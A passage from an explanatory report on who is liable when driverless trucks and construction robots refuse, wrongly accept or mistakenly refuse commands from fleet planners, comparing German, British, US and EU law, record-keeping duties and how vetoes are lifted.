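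This division is better than a veto that nobody can overrule or one that any remote operator can switch off. A person decides whether a technical offence is justified, but the machine's refusal stands when it detects danger. The weakness is that the vehicle may refuse because of a danger that isn't there, such as when it mistakes a plastic bag for a child. It must then stay where it is until the view changes or someone moves it. Section 1e concerns manoeuvres and does not expressly apply the same test to a route from a fleet planner.

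German civil law makes compensation simpler. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or the company that runs it, is liable for injury and damage that its operation causes, without proof of fault. Someone harmed because a vehicle followed a command it should have refused can claim from the keeper first, and the keeper can then pursue the planner's owner or the manufacturer. The EU's revised product liability rules, which also cover software, are relevant to the keeper's claim.

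Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on licensing. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives. For journeys with no responsible person on board, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and respond to problems. The regulator can order a company to correct a fault, provide redress or pay a penalty. The scheme would cover a planner's owner if it was also the licensed operator, making it easier to reach the people behind a bad order than it is with the Texas citation.

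Under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim of a crash that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The scheme excludes freight carried for payment, so it would compensate a person hit by the truck but not the owner of the broken beams. It also doesn't cover late delivery.

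Most of the 2024 Act still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the UK government brought forward pilots of commercial self-driving taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026, and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Freight fleets cannot get a permit through these pilots because they cover only passenger services.

### What a veto record has to contain

California requires a recorder that keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the manufacturer must preserve that data for three years. A truck travelling at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres in 30 seconds. The recording might show the truck passing the last turn-off before the weak bridge, but not the planner's order or the check in the yard. The requirement does not apply if there is no collision.

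German law comes closer to requiring the records needed to establish who is responsible for a refusal. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to store commands sent to the vehicle from outside, the times at which a supervisor approved a manoeuvre, and the state of the software. This duty applies when a supervisor intervenes, a crash or near-crash occurs, or operation is disrupted.

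A fleet operator could combine these ideas in one record for each tested command:

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The command as it arrived, with its sender, time, serial number and digital signature | Whether the planner issued it, and to this truck |
| The truck's measurements and their margins of error | What the truck could have known |
| The version and date of each map, limit and permit | Whether outdated data caused the decision |
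| The rule, the threshold and the software version | Who set the test, and which other trucks use it |
| The result and by how much the command passed or failed | Whether the violation was certain or only predicted |
| The fallbacks available and the one chosen | Whether the refusal or the stopping place caused the harm |
| Messages to the planner and its replies | Whether the planner repeated the order or kept an impossible schedule |
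| Each person's action, what their screen showed, and the moment control changed | Who was driving, and on what information |

The operator has to record accepted commands as well as refusals, because if the system accepts a command it should have refused, there is no refusal to examine. These records need not take much space. At 100 kilobytes per record, with images stored separately, the 10,000 daily commands in the previous section's example would produce one gigabyte of records a day.

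The planner's owner and the carrier should each keep a signed copy of the record, since each may later want to blame the other. Regulators also need the whole sequence of events, because a record that ends when the vehicle first stops can leave out the most serious part. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. According to the California Assembly, the state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the incident but paused it before the dragging.

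## Who answers for a refusal on the construction site

In Texas, one company receives the ticket when a driverless truck breaks traffic law. No single company is responsible in this way on a construction site, where at least eight parties can influence how a robot places a beam.

| Party | What it decides | How it could contribute to the bad command |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Deadline and budget | Leaves too little time to build the second support |
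| Designer | Shape and connections | Doesn't tell the builders that the beam needs both supports at once |
| Principal contractor | Order of work across the site | Starts the lift before checking the supports |
| Subcontractor | How its crew builds the supports | Falls behind, or marks the support as finished too early |
| Temporary-works engineer | Props and bracing | Specifies no prop in case the support is late |
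| Machine owner | Maintenance and calibration | Sends out a robot with a faulty force sensor |
| Robot maker | The safety layer | Supplies a test that can mistake timber for a support |
| Planner supplier | How the software stores and uses site data | Treats a scheduled support as a finished one |

One company may fill several of these roles, and contracts can shift costs among the parties. Legislators and regulators wrote most of the rules below for sites run by people. No court appears to have decided who is responsible for a construction robot's refusal, so applying the rules to robots requires interpretation.

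### Britain: duties follow control

In Great Britain, the *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (CDM 2015) set separate duties for clients, designers and contractors. If a project has more than one contractor, the client must appoint a principal designer to coordinate safety before construction and a principal contractor to coordinate it during construction. The client must also allow enough time for the work. Breaking these rules is a criminal offence, and several parties can be guilty over the same hazard.

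Regulation 19 applies when construction work may leave a structure in a "temporary state of weakness or instability". Those responsible must take all practicable steps to stop it collapsing and endangering anyone. Many other British safety duties require only what is "reasonably practicable", which lets a company weigh the cost against the risk. "Practicable" is stricter, so the cost of an idle crane would be a poor reason for not fitting a prop. Regulation 19 also requires temporary supports to withstand any foreseeable load, and forbids anyone to load a structure in a way that makes it unsafe.

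A contractor must meet these requirements for its own workers and for matters within its control. If one contractor operates the robot and another builds the supports, both may have duties under regulation 19. It is less clear whether the planner's supplier is a contractor, which CDM 2015 defines as anyone who carries out, manages or controls construction work as part of a business. A supplier that only licenses software probably is not a contractor, but one whose staff run the planner for the site may be. A company that uses a planner such as ScaffoldM3C, which adds props to a build sequence, may be acting as a designer of temporary works.

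The rules on excavations give the inspector something close to a legal veto. Where an excavation has supports or sloped sides to protect people, a competent person must inspect it at the start of each shift and after any event likely to have weakened it. If the inspector is not satisfied, regulation 22 bans construction work in the excavation until the problem is fixed. The ban covers work by machines as well as people, so the planner needs the inspector's finding before it sends an excavator.

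Old buildings may also have hidden weak points. HSE's *Structural stability during alteration, demolition and dismantling*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that commercial clients must give contractors the relevant information about a building's structure. A safety layer cannot account for a weakened column that the client knew about but never disclosed.

### The United States: four kinds of employer

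In the United States, OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999) lets inspectors cite more than one employer for the same hazard. An inspector first identifies each employer's role, then decides whether the employer did enough to meet that role's duties.

| Role | Main duty | Possible example if the robot releases the beam |
|---|---|---|
| Creating employer, which caused the hazard | Not to create conditions that break a standard | The company operating the robot |
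| Exposing employer, whose own employees are in danger | To look for hazards and protect its employees as far as its authority allows | An electrical contractor with a crew below |
| Correcting employer, which has the job of fixing the hazard | To take reasonable care to find and correct it | A company hired to install and maintain props |
| Controlling employer, which supervises the site | To take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations | The general contractor |

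An employer can have several roles. An exposing employer that cannot fix a hazard itself must ask for it to be fixed, warn its employees and protect them in some other way. If the danger is imminent, the employer may have to remove them from the job.

One of OSHA's examples closely resembles a dispute over a refused build step. A construction manager controls the schedule and the order of work but has no authority over safety under its contract. A subcontractor asks to start later, after another company has finished the guardrails. If the manager refuses, OSHA considers it a controlling employer and can cite it for the fall hazard. A manager who ordered the beam into place after a robot reported a missing support would be in a similar position.

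The example also suggests that a company, including a planner supplier, may be a controlling employer if it sets the sequence for a site and approves changes to it, whatever its contract says about safety. OSHA does not treat a company as controlling if it only reports safety problems to the owner and makes contract payments. A supplier that sells the planner and leaves the decisions to the contractor is probably not controlling either, but the policy does not mention software.

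A general contractor can rely on specialists, within limits. In one example, an electrical subcontractor with a good safety record assures the general contractor that its equipment is safe, and OSHA does not cite the general contractor for a hidden wiring fault. But OSHA can cite a general contractor that repeatedly finds violations and only points them out, because the contractor must also enforce the rules. By analogy, a general contractor could reasonably trust a robot operator with a good safety record, but not one whose robots had already released several unsupported beams.

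Under the policy, when no specific standard covers a hazard, OSHA can cite only exposing employers, and only under the general duty clause, which broadly requires employers to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. OSHA has no specific standard for robots. If a robot's arm endangers another company's workers in a way that no standard addresses, the robot's operator may avoid a citation. The beam is different because OSHA has a standard on supporting precast concrete.

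OSHA's multi-employer citation policy has remained in force despite numerous court challenges, according to Safety+Health's *Workplace exposure*. In *Acosta v. Hensel Phelps* (2018), a case about an unprotected excavation wall in Texas, a federal appeals court held that OSHA could cite a general contractor for a danger to a subcontractor's employees. The court relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so employers may challenge the policy again. States that run their own safety programmes do not have to adopt the policy.

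### A worker's stop and a robot's veto

Many contractors give their workers stop-work authority, a company rule that anyone who sees a serious danger may halt the job. The law gives this limited support. A US regulation protects employees from punishment for refusing a task if they reasonably believe it could kill or seriously injure them, have no reasonable alternative and lack time to have the danger corrected through the usual channels. Where possible, they must also have asked the employer to fix it. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), after two workers refused to walk on a wire screen from which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. British law protects workers who refuse because they reasonably believe they are in serious and imminent danger.

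Both laws protect a worker who refuses because of a reasonable mistake. A robot's veto threshold needs similar protection, because a company annoyed by false vetoes might change it to make the robot refuse less often.

A robot applies the same test late on a Friday as on a Monday morning, and a foreman can't persuade it to make an exception. But it tests only for what its programmers included, while a worker can also stop for reasons nobody anticipated, such as a creaking prop or a new crack. Workers should therefore keep the right to stop a step that a robot has accepted.

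A worker's stop normally applies to everyone near the danger, while a robot's veto stops only that robot. If the robot refuses to release the beam and nobody passes on the reason, a crew with an ordinary crane might place the next beam where the same support is missing. A veto about stability should therefore alert a supervisor, who can stop the other work in that area.

### Who may lift the veto

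Stopping work should be easier than restarting it, and British sites already apply this principle to temporary works. The code of practice, BS 5975, describes a temporary works coordinator who checks the supports and issues a permit before anyone loads them.

The best way to lift a veto is to correct the fact behind it and let the robot test the command again. If the second support is standing behind a stack of timber, someone can move the timber. If the robot still refuses, an engineer can send it a signed inspection result, provided that its software treats such a result as evidence from a separate source. The result should include:

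- the reason for the veto, and the reading or record that was wrong
- evidence from a source other than the one that failed, such as a survey of the support's position or a concrete test
- a calculation for the structure during and after the step, with its margin
- the beam, robot and location that the approval covers
- the time or change in conditions that ends the approval, such as high wind.

The planner's own record should not be enough for the robot to let go. Even with the engineer's approval, the robot should first run the gradual release test described earlier. If it still refuses, the crew can use a manually operated crane under a new lifting plan. That is safer than switching off the safety layer, because a person plans and watches the whole lift.

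The person responsible for the schedule should not make this decision alone. That person knows how much each hour of delay costs but may not know how close the structure is to collapse. False vetoes also make bad judgement look good. If nine vetoes in ten are false, a manager who overrides every one will be right 90% of the time. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all of the first 20 vetoes were false is only

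$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%.$$

There is an 88% chance that the manager has overridden at least one correct veto, perhaps without noticing because the structure happened to hold.

An engineer whom the contractor pays can also feel pressure to approve. The engineer should therefore be able to refuse without the project manager's consent, and a second person should confirm that the area below is clear. However, a site that works at night would then need an engineer on call. A supervisor could resolve simple errors faster, for example by cleaning a dirty camera and having the robot repeat the test.

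### EU law: the safety layer as part of the product

CDM 2015 and OSHA's policy mainly govern companies that do or manage the work. EU product law also places duties on the robot's maker before the machine reaches the site. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers construction robots and excavators. It generally excludes road trucks but covers machinery mounted on them, such as a loading crane.

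If a company sells a safety layer separately, the software can count as a safety component, and the seller has a manufacturer's duties. These include assessing the risks and showing that the product meets the Regulation's safety requirements. If the robot's maker builds the safety layer in, the maker is responsible for it as part of the robot.

Several of those requirements apply directly to a veto. Errors in a machine's control logic must not create hazards. A piece the machine is holding must not fall, even if the power or network fails. Operators must not be able to change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, so a site manager should not be able to lower a robot's veto threshold to save time.

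Under the Regulation, a contractor can also count as a manufacturer. Machines that work together under shared control "as an integral whole" can count as one machine, and a company that assembles such a machine for its own use is its manufacturer. The risk assessment must then cover interactions between the machines, such as two robots overloading one floor. A contractor that connects robots from several makers to one fleet planner could therefore take on duties that none of the makers has. It is unclear how closely the planner would have to coordinate the robots for this to apply.

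Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need either assessment by an independent body or an approved quality system. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that stops learning before delivery. Makers can assess many conventional safety layers themselves, but some types, such as logic units that ensure safety functions, need independent assessment unless they follow the relevant standards.

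The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation from 27 July 2026. The main requirements of the EU's AI Act will no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These are to apply by 2 August 2028.

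The new rules may apply to some planners. Under the Omnibus, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it is used only for purposes such as performance optimisation. A planner that chooses when robots place beams could fit either description. For the rules to apply, the machinery must also belong to a category that may need independent assessment. The UK government expects relatively few machinery products to qualify at present, according to a memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The Machinery Regulation will apply in Northern Ireland. Great Britain keeps its own 2008 regulations, but the government accepts machinery that meets the EU rules and plans to update the British ones along similar lines.

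### Software updates and compensation

A robot's safety layer may change many times after the sale. Under the Machinery Regulation, an update that the manufacturer planned for is not a "substantial modification". A change can be substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and if it makes certain further protective measures necessary. A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. There is some doubt about whether a contractor that weakens a veto in software meets the last condition, because the change clearly increases the risk, but the best remedy may be to reverse it rather than add a guard.

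The robot must be able to keep a record of each safety-software version for five years after its upload. For autonomous machines, data on the safety software's decisions must remain available for one year. The stated purpose of both records is to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the Regulation does not itself give an injured worker access to them.

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determines when a company must compensate people for harm from a defective product. EU countries had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The Omnibus did not amend it. The Directive covers software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove negligence. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence,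 and must presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. This defence fails if the defect came from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update in 2028 makes a robot sold in 2027 mistake timber for a support, the maker can be liable. The maker's liability is less clear if it updates a robot that it sold before the Directive applied, because the update might count as a new product.

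The Directive covers death, injury and some damage to private property. It does not cover property used only for professional purposes, or financial loss from delay alone. A worker hurt by the beam could claim under it, but the contractor could not claim the cost of the beam or an idle crane.

### What ISO 17757 adds

ISO 17757 is a safety standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. Its 2019 edition covers both the machine and the system around it, including positioning, digital terrain maps, detection of people and objects, task planning, communications and supervision. It would be useful for an autonomous excavator that takes orders from a fleet planner, because a fault in the map or the network can be as dangerous as one in the machine.

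The standard does not directly cover a robot that assembles beams, although many of its principles can apply to other autonomous machines on a site. It also does not replace an engineer's check of whether a dig would undermine a footing. Such standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a court could still treat a failure to follow one as evidence of carelessness.

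### A correct refusal that delays the crane

In the running example, the second support is missing, so the robot refuses to release the beam. The crew needs three hours to build the support. At the earlier rate of $600 an hour for an idle crane and its crew, the delay costs $1,800.

Nobody has been hurt and no structure has failed, so the contracts decide who pays. The subcontractor that finished late is an obvious candidate to pay, but the principal contractor may owe part of the cost if its planner wrongly recorded the support as finished. Suppose that, with a correct record, the planner would have given the crane other work for two of the three hours. A fair split would then charge the subcontractor $600 for the hour the crane would have been idle anyway and the principal contractor $1,200 for the other two. If the client caused the delay by changing the design, the contractors would normally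 seek the money from the client.

The robot's owner should not pay for a correct refusal, for the same reason that a carrier should not. The contract should include this exemption, because a penalty for "equipment downtime" might otherwise apply to the three hours the robot stood idle to prevent a collapse.

A robot's refusal also alerts the employer to a hazard. Under its policy, OSHA can cite an exposing employer that failed to protect its workers from a hazard someone else created, if the employer knew of the hazard or would have found it with reasonable diligence. If the robot reports a missing support and no one reads the message while a crew works below, OSHA could argue that the employer should have known. No court appears to have decided whether a robot's message by itself counts as the employer's knowledge.

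### A false refusal that leaves the beam half supported

Now suppose both supports are standing, but a stack of timber hides the second from the robot's camera. The robot rests one end of the beam on the first support and keeps holding the other. An engineer takes 40 minutes to confirm that the second support is in place, and the delay costs $400 in crane time.

When a robot's refusal delays work, the company operating it will probably bear the cost at first. It can recover the money from the maker if their contract limits mistaken refusals, but many suppliers exclude or cap liability for delay. For hired machines, the Construction Plant-hire Association's model conditions, common in Britain, generally make the hirer responsible for the work of an operator who comes with the machine. It is unsettled whether a clause written for a human operator also covers the owner's software.

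A cautious refusal does not by itself break safety law, but somebody has to manage the hazard of the half-supported beam. In Britain, regulation 19 would require all practicable steps to prevent a collapse that could endanger people. In one of OSHA's examples, an employer damages guardrails that it has no authority to repair. It keeps everyone away from the edge and tells the controlling employer, so OSHA does not cite it. The robot's operator should likewise clear the area, report the problem and arrange a prop.

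If the operator does nothing and the robot drops the beam when its battery runs out, the operator's inaction and the robot's design matter more than the false refusal. The operator had time to act, and the maker may have supplied a machine that releases its load when it loses power. In the EU, such a design could breach the Machinery Regulation and help an injured worker prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

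### A missed refusal that leads to collapse

In the worst case, the second support is missing, the robot's vision system misclassifies the timber as that support, and the robot lets go of the beam. The beam falls and injures an electrician who works for another subcontractor.

In the United States, workers' compensation would normally pay the electrician's medical costs and part of the lost wages without proof of fault. In return, the electrician usually cannot sue their own employer. They may be able to sue the robot's operator, the general contractor, the robot's maker and the planner's supplier, although some states also protect a general contractor from such claims. In a claim against the maker, the electrician could argue that a gradual release test would have detected the missing support. OSHA could separately cite the employers on site according to their roles.

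In Britain, the electrician would usually have to prove negligence, because a breach of CDM 2015 does not generally create a right to compensation by itself. If the robot's operator had been hurt instead, they could potentially rely on the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, which makes an employer liable when equipment it provided injures an employee because of a defect that was someone else's fault, such as the manufacturer's. The employer can then pursue the manufacturer. No reported decision appears to apply the Act to a robot's faulty safety test.

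In the EU, the electrician could claim against the robot's maker under the Product Liability Directive if the robot is recent enough. When several companies are liable for the same injury, the electrician can claim the full amount from any of them. If the robot was defective, the planner's false record does not reduce what the maker owes the electrician, even if that record helped cause the accident. The maker can try to recover a share from the planner's supplier afterwards.

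The broken beam and the lost weeks are business losses, so they fall under the project's contracts and any insurance. The companies would probably dispute whether the planner, the safety layer or the late support was the main cause, and the answer may differ under each contract.
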